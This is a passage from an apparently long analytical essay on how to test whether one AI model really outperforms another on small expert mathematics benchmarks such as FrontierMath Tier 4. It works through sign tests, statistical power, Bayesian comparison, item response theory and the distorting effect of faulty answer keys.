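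A six-problem lead is significant only if the trailing model solved nothing that the leader missed. A split of 7 to 1 is also a six-problem lead, but its p-value is 0.07. A split of 10 to 2, an eight-problem lead, has a p-value of 0.039. The table shows the smallest significant lead for each number of problems that only the trailing model solved (author's arithmetic).

| Solved only by the trailing model | Solved only by the leader | Lead | On 48 problems | On 41 problems | p |
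|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 12.5 points | 14.6 points | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 14.6 | 17.1 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 18.8 | 22.0 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 18.8 | 22.0 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 20.8 | 24.4 | 0.041 |

On 48 problems, a lead of 15 or more is statistically significant no matter how many of the same problems both models solved. For a lead of 6 to 14, the two total scores may not be enough to tell whether the difference is significant.

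If an evaluator decides before the test to ask only whether a new model beats an old one, they can drop the factor of two from the p-value, and a five-problem lead is then enough. Choosing the direction after seeing the scores halves the p-value without justification.

Approximations designed for large samples overstate significance on small benchmarks. Wang shows that the sign test is roughly equivalent to dividing *b* − *c* by the square root of *b* + *c* and comparing the result with a bell curve, but says this approximation needs many discordant problems. For a split of 4 to 0, it gives a p of 0.046, while the exact value is 0.125. Miller's paired interval for the same split on 48 problems runs from 0.4 to 16.2 points (author's arithmetic). This excludes zero, so a four-problem lead would count as significant by that method too.

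The exact test is arguably too strict. With eight discordant problems, only an 8 to 0 split is significant at the 5% level, and two equal models would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. A variant called the mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value to 0.031 for a 5 to 0 split and 0.039 for a 7 to 1 split. However, its false alarm rate can exceed 5%. With five discordant problems, two equal models would produce a clean sweep, and therefore a false alarm, 6.25% of the time (author's arithmetic).

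A more basic objection is that coin tosses are irrelevant to research mathematics, since no model solves a Tier 4 problem by luck. Wang agrees that if a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object to a sample size of one. But when two models, A and B, have each solved several problems, the question is whether one solves more. Wang imagines a mixed model that tosses a coin on every problem and submits either A's answer or B's. The mixed model never guesses an answer, yet its score varies from run to run on the problems that only one of A and B solves, just as a guesser's would.

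### Three comparisons on Tier 4

For GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, p is 1 however much their solved problems overlap. The problems that only one of them solved could split anywhere from 1 to 0 up to 6 to 5, and a lead of one is the smallest possible in an odd number of coin tosses. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in its grading of one problem and credited GPT-5 Pro with solving it. If that made the lead two problems, p would still be at least 0.5 (author's arithmetic).

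It is less clear whether GPT-5.2 Pro's six-problem lead over Gemini 3 Pro is real. According to Epoch AI's running count, all models together had solved 13 problems before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of them. Gemini 3 Pro's nine must be among the 13, so it solved zero, one or two problems that GPT-5.2 Pro missed (author's arithmetic).

| Both solved | Only GPT-5.2 Pro | Only Gemini 3 Pro | Neither | p |
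|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 33 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 32 | 0.070 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 | 31 | 0.109 |

Only the first is significant, and one more solved problem could have changed that. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's attempts failed for technical reasons. If one of them had succeeded, the lead would have been five problems, and no split would be significant.

GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may also be six problems. In OpenAI's launch scores, Astra solved 40 of 41 problems and Sol solved 34, to the nearest whole problem. If Sol's count is right, the p-value depends on whether Sol solved the one problem Astra missed. If Sol missed it too, the problems that only one model solved split 6 to 0 in Astra's favor, and the p-value is 0.031. If Sol solved it, they split 7 to 1, and the p-value is 0.070.

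Sol probably also missed the one problem that Astra missed in its launch run. On 22 September 2026, almost three weeks after the launch, 量子位 reported that Astra had just solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had yet solved. That must be the problem Astra missed at launch, and Sol can't have solved it either, so the split would be 6 to 0. This assumes that Epoch AI's list of solved problems already included the results of the launch run.

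A p-value of 0.031 is still weak evidence. One more right answer for Sol would have pushed it above 0.05. The test also assumes one planned run per model, whereas OpenAI reports the best score from several effort settings. In addition, anyone who tests many pairs of models will find some significant gaps by chance. However, Astra also scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 and Sol 162. Together with the Tier 4 result, this makes it hard to believe that the two models are equally good at mathematics.

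### How often two models disagree

The verdict depends heavily on the overlap, so it helps to know how many discordant problems to expect. Wang measured this by comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, using millions of individual answers. Some benchmarks had only one answer per question, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model.

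On most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired gap was close to the standard error of one model's score:

$$SE(A-B)\approx SE(A)$$

This is the unpaired standard error divided by √2, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' results. The correlation between the two GPT-5 Pro runs is 0.62 (author's arithmetic).

The theory behind the rule uses the same Beta distribution of solve rates that Wang applies to a single model. If two models have the same solve rate *u* on a problem, the probability that exactly one of them solves it is 2*u*(1 − *u*). Averaging this over the distribution gives *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is their pass@1. On 48 problems, the expected number of these discordant results is 12 for two models that solve half the set and about five for two models at 12.5%. GPT-5 Pro's two runs differed on four problems.

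The rule suggests that a lead of six problems is too small to use as a working threshold. With 12 discordant problems, the smallest significant split is 10 to 2, a lead of eight. For GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the rule predicts between nine and ten discordant problems (author's arithmetic). The closest split is 8 to 2, a lead of six, which has a p-value of 0.109.

Wang found some exceptions to the rule. Models near chance on multiple-choice tests disagree more than it predicts, and two entries on SWE-bench Verified were outliers because one used a fixed filter instead of generating a fresh answer. FrontierMath may be another exception. GPT-5's run-to-run variance on the first three tiers was half what the theory predicts, so two models would disagree less often than the rule predicts if they can solve the same problems, and more often if they can solve different ones. The rule is a reasonable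 substitute when a developer publishes only totals, but the list of solved problems is much better.

### Pairing and averaging together

Pairing removes the variation in question difficulty that the two models share, and averaging over several runs removes the run-to-run variation. Wang illustrates the combined effect with HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex. The table shows how large the gap between two typical models scoring near 50% would have to be to be statistically significant.

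| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold by about a quarter, while doing both lowers it by two-thirds or more. Pairing single runs leaves all the run-to-run variation, and averaging without pairing leaves the variation from problem difficulty that affects both models. With both removed, the remaining variation comes from problems that suit one model better than the other. For most pairs of models in Wang's data, this was smaller than the run-to-run variation, and on MATH-500 its standard error was typically less than half as large.

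The gain from averaging is largest for two closely related models. Wang compares two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from the choice of problems was about a sixth of the standard error from run-to-run variation. Averaging 36 answers per question would make the two errors equal, and their combined standard error would be √2/6, or 24%, of the original run-to-run error. In practice, averaging over five successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised the gap from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

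Frontier models from different companies probably gain less. In Epoch AI's pool of FrontierMath runs, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other group of runs had solved, and averaging doesn't remove differences like that.

Averaging also removes the six-problem threshold, which applies only to single runs. Suppose one model's solve rate is 20 points higher on each of ten problems and the same on the other 38. It would lead by only two problems on average, or about four points. But with enough runs to show which model does better on each of the ten problems, it would lead on all ten, and the sign test would give a p of 0.002 (author's arithmetic).

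The drawback is that differences too small to matter also become significant. In another of Wang's examples, models A and B have a 60% and 61% chance, respectively, of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Enough runs will show that B is better, yet both models would get every question right if they answered by majority vote over enough runs. Researchers have to decide separately how large a gap matters, because a significance test can't determine that.

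### The probability that one model is better

Calculating a p-value assumes that the two models are equally good, so the result is not the probability that they are. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation that gives the probability that one model is better than the other, which is what most readers want to know.

If only the totals are available, each model gets its own Beta distribution, as for a single score. A computer draws thousands of pairs of values, one from each distribution, and the share of pairs in which A's value is higher estimates the probability that A is better. With uniform priors, that probability is 62% for GPT-5 Pro over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 92% for GPT-5.2 Pro over Gemini 3 Pro, and 98.5% for Astra over Sol if Sol solved 34 problems (author's arithmetic).

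The paired version uses all four groups of problems. The computer draws 10,000 combinations of an accuracy for A, an accuracy for B and a correlation between their results. It then weights each combination by the probability that it would produce the observed counts:

$$w=\theta_{\text{both}}^{\,S}\;\theta_{A\,\text{only}}^{\,T}\;\theta_{B\,\text{only}}^{\,U}\;\theta_{\text{neither}}^{\,V}$$

*S*, *T*, *U* and *V* are the numbers of problems in the four groups, and each *θ* is the probability that a problem falls in the corresponding group under the combination drawn. Resampling the combinations according to these weights gives an interval for the gap and the probability that A is ahead.

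Bowyer and colleagues tested this on simulated pairs of models whose results were positively correlated in most cases, using the same test sizes and range of accuracies as in their single-model experiment. With few questions, intervals from the paired normal approximation and the bootstrap contained the true gap much less often than their stated coverage, while the paired Bayesian intervals came close to it. When the researchers fixed the two accuracies at the same value, the normal approximation did about as well as the Bayesian method, but it did worse when the accuracies were 3 or 8 points apart.

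These simulations also favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because the main experiment drew its data from the distributions the method uses as its prior. But in tests with mismatched priors, its coverage still approached the target at least as quickly as that of the paired normal approximation.

A uniform prior for each model makes either one equally likely to be better before the test, which is odd when one is the other's successor. A 95% probability that one model is better is also a looser standard than a two-sided p of 0.05, which corresponds to roughly 97.5%. And a high probability that one model is better doesn't mean that it is much better.

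### Overlapping error bars

A gap between two models can be significant even when their error bars overlap, so the common practice of checking for overlap can miss a real difference. Astra's 95% Wilson interval runs from 87% to nearly 100%, and Sol's, for 34 of 41, runs from 69% to 91% (author's arithmetic). These intervals overlap, but a split of 6 to 0 is significant.

Two 95% intervals fail to overlap only if the gap between the scores exceeds 1.96 times the sum of the two standard errors. The unpaired test requires a gap of 1.96 times the square root of the sum of their squares, which is always smaller. For two models near 50% on 48 problems, the overlap check requires a gap of 28 points and the unpaired test 20. Two intervals that just touch correspond to an unpaired p of about 0.006. With pairing, Wang's rule lowers the required gap to 14 points, although the exact test would usually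 require about 17 (author's arithmetic).

Readers can make the opposite mistake with Epoch AI's one-standard-error bars, because bars that short may not overlap even when the evidence for a difference is weak. Without rounding, GPT-5.2 Pro's bar runs from 24.6% to 37.9% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 13.1% to 24.4%. The bars don't overlap, but the unpaired p-value is 0.15 (author's arithmetic).

### Why "not significant" does not mean equal

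GPT-5 Pro's one-problem lead over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was not significant, but that doesn't show that the two models are equally good. The unpaired 95% interval for the gap runs from −11 to 15 points, so these results can't exclude a true difference of ten points. Since both models score below 13% on this test, a difference that large would mean one is perhaps twice as capable as the other.

Treating "not significant" as "equal" also leads to contradictions. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, Gemini 3 Pro nine and GPT-5.2 Pro 15. The three-problem gap between the first two can't be significant, and the six-problem gap between the last two isn't either if Gemini 3 Pro solved even one problem that GPT-5.2 Pro missed. If both pairs were equal, GPT-5 Pro would equal GPT-5.2 Pro. But the gap between those two is significant however many problems both solved, with p at most 0.023, or 0.039 after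 the regrading that gave GPT-5 Pro a seventh problem (author's arithmetic).

To show that two models are about equally good, one must first choose the largest difference that counts as equal, perhaps five points, and then show that the whole interval for the gap lies within that margin. Tier 4 has too few problems to show this with a single run of each model. Even if two models both scored 12.5% on the 48 problems, Wang's rule would give an interval extending about nine points on either side of zero (author's arithmetic).

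## How small a gap a few dozen problems can detect

A significance test can miss a real difference, and on a small benchmark it usually does. If one model's true solve rate on all such problems were five percentage points higher than another's, single runs of both on Tier 4 would show a significant difference less than one time in ten. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Evaluators usually set power at 80% and calculate the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true gap they would detect that often. They can do this before running the benchmark, and Miller suggests using the result to decide whether to run it.

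### Miller's formula

Repeated measurements of a gap scatter around the true gap, *δ*, with some standard error. A measured gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. On a bell curve, 80% of measurements land above the point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. The test therefore has 80% power when that point sits exactly on the significance threshold:

$$\delta-0.84\,SE=1.96\,SE\quad\Rightarrow\quad\delta=2.8\,SE$$

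The standard error combines problem-selection and run-to-run variance, as it does for a single score. Writing it out gives Miller's formula:

$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of problems, *K_A* and *K_B* are the numbers of runs, and *σ_A*² and *σ_B*² are the two models' run-to-run variances per problem. The term *ω*² measures how much the true gap between the models' solve rates varies from problem to problem.

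Miller illustrates the formula with *ω*² = 1/9 and a run-to-run variance of 1/6 for each model. With these values, the minimum detectable difference on 48 problems is 27 points (13 problems) with one run each, 15 points with ten runs each and 13.5 points with an unlimited number (author's arithmetic).

Low power also makes significant results misleading. With these variances and one run per model, a true gap of five points has an 8% chance of reaching significance. The measured gap would have to be at least 19 points to be significant, almost four times the true gap, and about one in twelve significant results would favour the weaker model (author's arithmetic).

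Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of problems needed to detect a chosen gap:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B)}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,400 problems with one run each, or about 350 with very many runs each (author's arithmetic). In Miller's example, detecting a three-point gap between models with no run-to-run variance takes 969 questions, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

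The formula relies on the normal approximation, which overstates power for a set this small. With 48 problems, the exact sign test has about 70% power to detect a 27-point gap and 80% power to detect a gap of about 30 points (author's arithmetic).

### When two models find the same problems hard

If the gap between the two models' solve rates is the same on every problem, *ω*² is zero. In Miller's example the solve rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so *ω*² is (1 − *ρ*)/6, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two models' solve rates. His figure of 1/9 for *ω*² corresponds to a correlation of one third. The table shows the minimum detectable difference on 48 problems for several correlations (author's arithmetic).

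| Correlation of solve rates | One run each | Ten runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 points | 18.1 points | 16.5 points |
| 1/3 (Miller's 1/9) | 27.0 | 15.4 | 13.5 |
| 1/2 | 26.1 | 13.8 | 11.7 |
| 0.9 | 23.9 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Agreement between the models has little effect on the smallest detectable gap when each model is run once, because run-to-run variance is much larger, but it almost entirely determines that gap when there are many runs. Two versions of the same model might be near the bottom row, so a developer checking whether a change to its own model helped can detect much smaller gaps than someone comparing two companies' models.

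Miller's variances are probably too high for single runs, because real solve rates tend to bunch near 0% and 100%, where a model's answers vary less from run to run. Under Wang's rule, a paired gap has about the same standard error as one model's score. For models near 50% on 48 problems, the minimum detectable difference is then still 20 points, or about ten problems (author's arithmetic).

### The floor and the ceiling

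As scores approach 0% or 100%, their standard errors shrink, but the room for a gap between models shrinks faster. By Wang's rule, a model at 97.5% on 41 problems has a standard error of 2.4 points and a minimum detectable difference of 6.8 points. A better model could lead it by at most 2.5 points, which is too little to detect (author's arithmetic).

The exact test leads to the same conclusion. On single runs, a lead must be at least six problems to be significant. Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41, so even a model with a perfect score would lead it by only five, too few to be significant. The test has an 80% chance of separating a model from a flawless one only if the weaker model's solve rate is below about 81%. On the original 48 problems, a model needs a solve rate of about 16% to have the same chance of significantly outperforming one that solves nothing (author's arithmetic), and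 the best model at launch scored 6%.

The record score on Tier 4 passed 16% in late 2025 and 81% by June 2026, so the benchmark was well suited to ranking the leading models for little more than half a year.

More runs don't make a saturated tier useful again for comparing models. Suppose two models always solve 38 of the 41 problems and differ only on the other three. Unlimited runs would measure their solve rates on those three exactly, but even if the same model did better on all of them, the sign test would give a p of 0.25. If the models instead solved the easy problems 99% and 97% of the time, many runs could detect the difference, but it would be a difference in reliability and wouldn't show which model can do harder mathematics.

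When two models both score near the maximum on a benchmark, their scores can be close even if the models differ greatly on harder problems. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research, compares two Qwen models that score 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an earlier materials test, but are 18.7 points apart on FrontierMat's harder problems.

### Whether hardness makes up for small numbers

A single success can be convincing if the problem is hard enough. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem of Erdős's, and this clearly matters even without an error bar. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results "an existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. By extension, a few dozen very hard problems might be as informative as hundreds of ordinary ones.

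A hard problem with an unguessable answer does carry more information than a multiple-choice question. When questions have four options, guessing adds noise and shrinks the gap between a strong model and a weak one by a quarter. For models that know about half the answers, 48 unguessable problems give about as much information as 80 four-option questions (author's arithmetic). That is still far short of the hundreds of problems that the power formula requires.

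Wang replies that if a problem is so hard that a success would be astonishing, the model will almost certainly fail and the evaluator will learn almost nothing. In information theory, where the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, a success that had a 1% chance carries 6.6 bits, but an attempt with a 1% chance of success yields only 0.08 bits on average. About 12 such attempts provide as much information as one attempt at a problem with a 50% chance of success (author's arithmetic).

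Wang argues that once models start to succeed, comparisons between them have to meet the ordinary statistical standard. On the Erdős benchmark, for example, five models made 340 attempts and 338 scored zero. GPT-6 Astra's two successes prove that it can solve open problems within the budget, but a 2 to 0 split against any other model gives a p-value of 0.5. If the two solutions had gone to the five models at random, the same model would have got both a fifth of the time (author's arithmetic).

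A Tier 4 record from the middle of the scale also supports an existence claim better than it supports a ranking. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google's system of that name solved 23 of the 48 problems, including three that no earlier system had solved. It missed two that other systems had solved. The three first solutions are good evidence that the system could do something new, though it probably also used more computing than its predecessors. Its five-problem lead over GPT-5.4 Pro can't be significant on single runs. If the true gap were that large, a single run of each system would detect it between a fifth and a third of the time, depending on whether one uses Miller's variances or Wang's rule (author's arithmetic).

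Announcements of successes also tend to omit the number of failures. When OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many.

### More problems

The table applies Miller's variances to sets of several sizes (author's arithmetic).

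| Problems | One run each | Ten runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.4 points | 21.3 points | 18.7 points |
| 41 (current Tier 4) | 29.2 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| 68 (FrontierMath Erdős) | 22.6 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| 290 (FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3) | 11.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 |

Writing more problems would be expensive. At the $7,500 reward once offered for each Tier 4 problem, 350 problems would cost $2.6 million and 1,400 would cost $10.5 million, not including the cost of checking them (author's arithmetic). Other fields have spent similar sums. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate of about $2 million for CUAD, a set of 510 contracts labelled by law students and reviewed by lawyers. In research mathematics, though, there may be too few willing specialists even if there is enough money.

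FrontierMat is a larger expert set, with about 330 problems, judging by its report that no general-purpose model solved 129 of them, or 39%. FrontierMat resampled its problems 10,000 times, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the resamples. Both GPT-6 models ranked above the other three in 94%.

The 129 unsolved problems contributed nothing to that ranking, so a benchmark's total number of problems overstates how many can separate models. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can formalize textbook mathematics in Lean, using 341 tasks. All nine models solved the same 129 tasks, and none solved another 59. Only the remaining 153, or 45%, distinguished any model from another. Someone with money for 50 more problems would do best to commission ones that current models solve about half the time. But those would soon become too easy, and benchmark developers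 have good reason to want problems that last.

### More runs

Running each model several times is the easiest way to detect smaller gaps, because it requires only more computing, while adding problems requires mathematicians. With 48 problems and Miller's variances, running each model four times instead of once reduces the minimum detectable difference from 27 points to 18 (author's arithmetic).

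Repeated runs may help less on very hard problems. On FrontierMath's first three tiers, GPT-5's run-to-run variance was 0.054, a third of Miller's figure, because the model failed so many problems every time. If two models had that variance on 48 problems, and *ω*² stayed at 1/9, the smallest detectable gap would be 19 points with one run each and 13.5 points with unlimited runs (author's arithmetic). Repeated runs can also be expensive. Ten runs of one model on the Erdős benchmark could cost $204,000 at its limit of $300 per problem.

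In *Riemann-Bench*, Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026) took this remedy close to its limit. Their company, the data vendor Surge AI, commissioned 25 research-level problems and ran seven models 100 times on each. The scores ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Garre and colleagues call the measurements stable and reproducible. That is right for these 25 problems, since the run-to-run standard error of a 6% score is at most half a percentage point.

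However, each problem is worth four points, which is also the gap between the best and worst models, so a single problem that one model always solves and another never does would be enough to produce it. If the 6% score is used to estimate how the model would do on similar problems, its standard error could be anywhere from 0.5 points, if the model has the same small chance of solving every problem, to 4.7 points, if it always solves some problems and never solves the rest (author's arithmetic). Garre and colleagues publish neither error bars nor results for each problem, so readers can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

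### Partial credit and expert reading

Wang observes that interviewers learn a lot about a person from a few hard questions because they watch how the person solves them. A benchmark like Tier 4 records only whether the answer is right or wrong, one bit per problem, after hours of work by the model. Wang argues that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, they will probably have to extract more information from each problem.

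Partial credit is one way to detect smaller gaps. For a given average score, results vary most when each one is either 0 or 1, so awarding fractions reduces the variance. It helps more when the parts of a problem test different things. If each of 48 problems had four separately graded parts, the set would be equivalent to about 77 independent questions if results on the parts of a problem had a correlation of 0.5, and about 56 if the correlation were 0.8 (author's arithmetic). Partial credit should help most when scores are near zero, where it can distinguish a model that solves half of a problem from one that makes no progress.

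Partial credit is hard to award. Tier 4's script can't award it, and splitting a problem into parts can reveal how to solve it. IMProofBench, a set of 39 research-level proof problems, does use subquestions. *First Proof* (2026) notes that software can grade these but that experts still have to check the full proofs.

First Proof relies on experts for both its questions and its grading. Its ten questions come from its authors' unpublished research. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems, and 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. The referees judged novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness, and they could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

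Expert review tells a mathematician far more about each solution than a script could. An expert can also catch a lucky shortcut, as some Tier 4 authors did. But the round took between 78 and 117 reviews (author's arithmetic), and every new system would need more. Adamczewski and Bloom also consider the judgments subjective. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) objects that manual grading and small scale make First Proof hard to use for fast, rigorous evaluation. Anyone using First Proof to rank models still has a sample of only ten problems, however carefully the referees read the answers.

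### Models of problem difficulty

Item response theory, which testing agencies use for school and university exams, tries to get more out of the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its common two-parameter form, a model with ability *θ* solves problem *j* with probability

$$P_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

where *b_j* is the problem's difficulty and *a_j* its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models just above that difficulty from models just below. The information that the problem provides about ability is *a_j*²*P_j*(1 − *P_j*), which is highest when the model has an even chance. A problem that it solves 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much (author's arithmetic), which is the ceiling effect again.

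*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses these quantities to shorten long benchmarks. An evaluator can pick a fixed subset of informative questions, or an adaptive test can choose each question based on the answers so far. This reduces computation when there are thousands of questions. Tier 4 has only 41 problems, which is too few to drop any, and selecting among them can't add information.

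The difficulty and discrimination values also have to be estimated from models' results, and few models have attempted any small expert set. In simulations for *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the error in these values fell with the square root of the number of models tested, so halving the error takes four times as many models. The error was smaller when the researchers used the models' probabilities of answering correctly instead of single right-or-wrong results, but estimating those probabilities for Tier 4 would take many runs. FrontierMat's developers measured discrimination by correlating results on each problem with results on the rest, and found a median of 0.36. They had only six models, and with that many a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant (author's arithmetic), so the values for individual problems mean very little.

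More elaborate methods have not solved this. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) accounts for uncertainty in its estimates when selecting questions, but at 50 questions, the smallest subset tested, it did slightly worse than selection that ignores this uncertainty. Wang is sceptical of the whole approach when run-to-run variance is high, because a surprising result on a problem may then be due to chance rather than the problem itself.

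Item response theory is better used to place models on one scale using Tier 4 and the easier tiers together. Two models that both fail almost all of Tier 4 could still differ clearly on the other 290 problems. This approach assumes a single underlying ability, so that a model that does better on easier problems also does better on harder ones. *AutoformBench* offers some support for that assumption. Its nine models showed no broad specialization by field, and Astra solved 10 of the 16 algebraic topology tasks, while no other model solved any of the remaining six. The assumption is weaker on FrontierMath, given the 14 problems that only ChatGPT Agent solved.

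## Errors that more runs do not remove

Confidence intervals and significance tests allow only for chance. They take for granted that every correct answer earns its point and every attempt runs to the end, and a comparison of two models also assumes equal conditions. When one of these assumptions fails, the score tends to shift in the same direction in every run. Statisticians call such a consistent error bias, and it combines with the standard error as follows:

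$$\text{typical error}=\sqrt{SE^2+\text{bias}^2}$$

When a model solves about half of 48 problems, its score has a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. A bias of one problem, or 2.1 points, raises the typical error only to 7.5 points. But if the bias is as large as the standard error, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 83% of the time, and if the bias is twice the standard error, only 48% of the time (author's arithmetic).

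### Faulty problems and answer keys

While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The grading script for one had rejected correct answers. Epoch AI regraded the existing answers, and GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three effort settings each gained a point. The other problem had an error in its statement, which made the old answers useless. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it.

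GPT-5.2 Pro's announced total of 15 appears to include both problems. Without them, its total would have been 13, and its lead over Gemini 3 Pro would have been four problems instead of six. A four-problem lead would not be significant, however much the two models' results overlapped. The correction raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score by 4.2 points, compared with a standard error of 6.7 (author's arithmetic).

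Models at or below 10% did not get a new attempt at the corrected problem. This probably lowered their scores very little, since a model with a one-in-ten chance of solving it would lose 0.2 points on average (author's arithmetic).

The same faults can reverse a narrow lead. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting scored 17%, or eight problems, one fewer than Gemini 3 Pro. If one more answer in the key were wrong and had cost only GPT-5.2 a point, correcting it would tie the two models. Correcting two such errors would put GPT-5.2 ahead.

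These two faults were a small part of the total. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. A human review followed. The second version, released in June, corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five, according to Epoch AI's log of changes. Including the 12 corrections and seven removals in Tier 4, 147 of 350 problems were corrected or removed, or 42%. In Tier 4 alone, it was 19 of 50, or 38% (author's arithmetic).

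Earlier estimates were far lower. When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. When it estimated how much of the benchmark models could solve, it used 10% as a cautious upper figure for the error rate, a quarter of what the audit found.

Faults are hard to find partly because every model fails a faulty problem, just as it would a very difficult one. Suppose 10% of the problems have wrong answer keys. If a model solves 20% of the sound problems, only about one in eight of its failures comes from a wrong key. If it solves 90%, more than half do (author's arithmetic). Checking failures therefore becomes a more efficient way to find faults as models improve.

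### How the errors limited scores

A model that answers every problem correctly still loses a point for each wrong answer key. If all 19 faults in Tier 4 were among the 48 private problems, and each caused the correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 29 of 48, or 60%. If only a third of the problems had faults that serious, the highest possible score would have been 67% (author's arithmetic).

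By the time Google's AI co-mathematician had solved its 23 problems, AI systems had together solved 25 of the 48. With a limit of 29 solvable problems, only four were left to solve (author's arithmetic), though readers could reasonably have concluded that almost half the tier was still beyond AI.

The audit also weakens the October 2025 estimate that less than 70% of Tiers 1 to 3 was within models' reach. Between 162 and 172 of the 290 private problems were sound, depending on how many of the faulty problems were among the ten public ones. Models had already been credited with solving 165 (author's arithmetic). Some of those were probably faulty, so some sound problems may have remained unsolved. But many of the problems that seemed too hard for the models may have been marked unsolved because the answer key was wrong.

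Wrong answer keys also shrink the gaps between models' scores, because a problem that no model can get credit for adds nothing to any score. With 19 such problems among 48, a true lead of ten problems would show up as about six on average (author's arithmetic). If the faults fall evenly across the fields of mathematics, they make a ranking less certain without favouring any model. This is consistent with *The Epoch Brief* (2026), in which Epoch AI announced a new version that fixed these "small but critical errors" and reported that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed similar.

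### Before and after the audit

Before-and-after scores for individual models are scarce. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting firm Digital Applied, gives them for two systems, but it draws partly on a secondary leaderboard.

| System | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 35.4% | 72.5% |
| AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% |

It is hard to attribute most of GPT-5.5's rise to the corrected problems, as Digital Applied does on the grounds that the model itself had not changed. GPT-5.5 first solved 17 of 48 problems. Its second score doesn't match any whole number out of 41, but it equals 29 of 40, so one attempt probably went unscored. Removing seven problems can't add right answers, and correcting twelve can add at most twelve, so these changes alone could bring the total to 29 only if GPT-5.5 had missed all twelve before, solved all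 twelve once corrected, and lost none of its original 17 right answers to the removals (author's arithmetic).

The audit could therefore explain the whole rise only if GPT-5.5 solved all twelve corrected problems and had solved none of the seven that Epoch AI removed. In that case, it solved 17 of the other 29 problems, or 59%. At that rate, it would solve about seven of the twelve corrected problems, for an overall score near 59%, and would solve all twelve about once in 600 tries (author's arithmetic). Unless the corrected problems were unusually easy, a luckier run or different settings probably contributed. The Decoder puts GPT-5.5 at about 75% on the second version, which would require even more correct answers.

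The rise in the score of Google's AI co-mathematician is easier to explain. Going from 23 of 48 to 31 of 41 would require solving eight of the twelve corrected problems, or 67%, which is lower than the 79% it would have had on the others (author's arithmetic). But its first score is hard to compare with other models' scores because it ran without the computing limits applied to them.

Digital Applied also presents it as reassuring that the correction did not change the ordering, but its table has both scores for only two systems, so it compares only one pair. Epoch AI's statement that the rankings are similar is better evidence because it covers the whole leaderboard.

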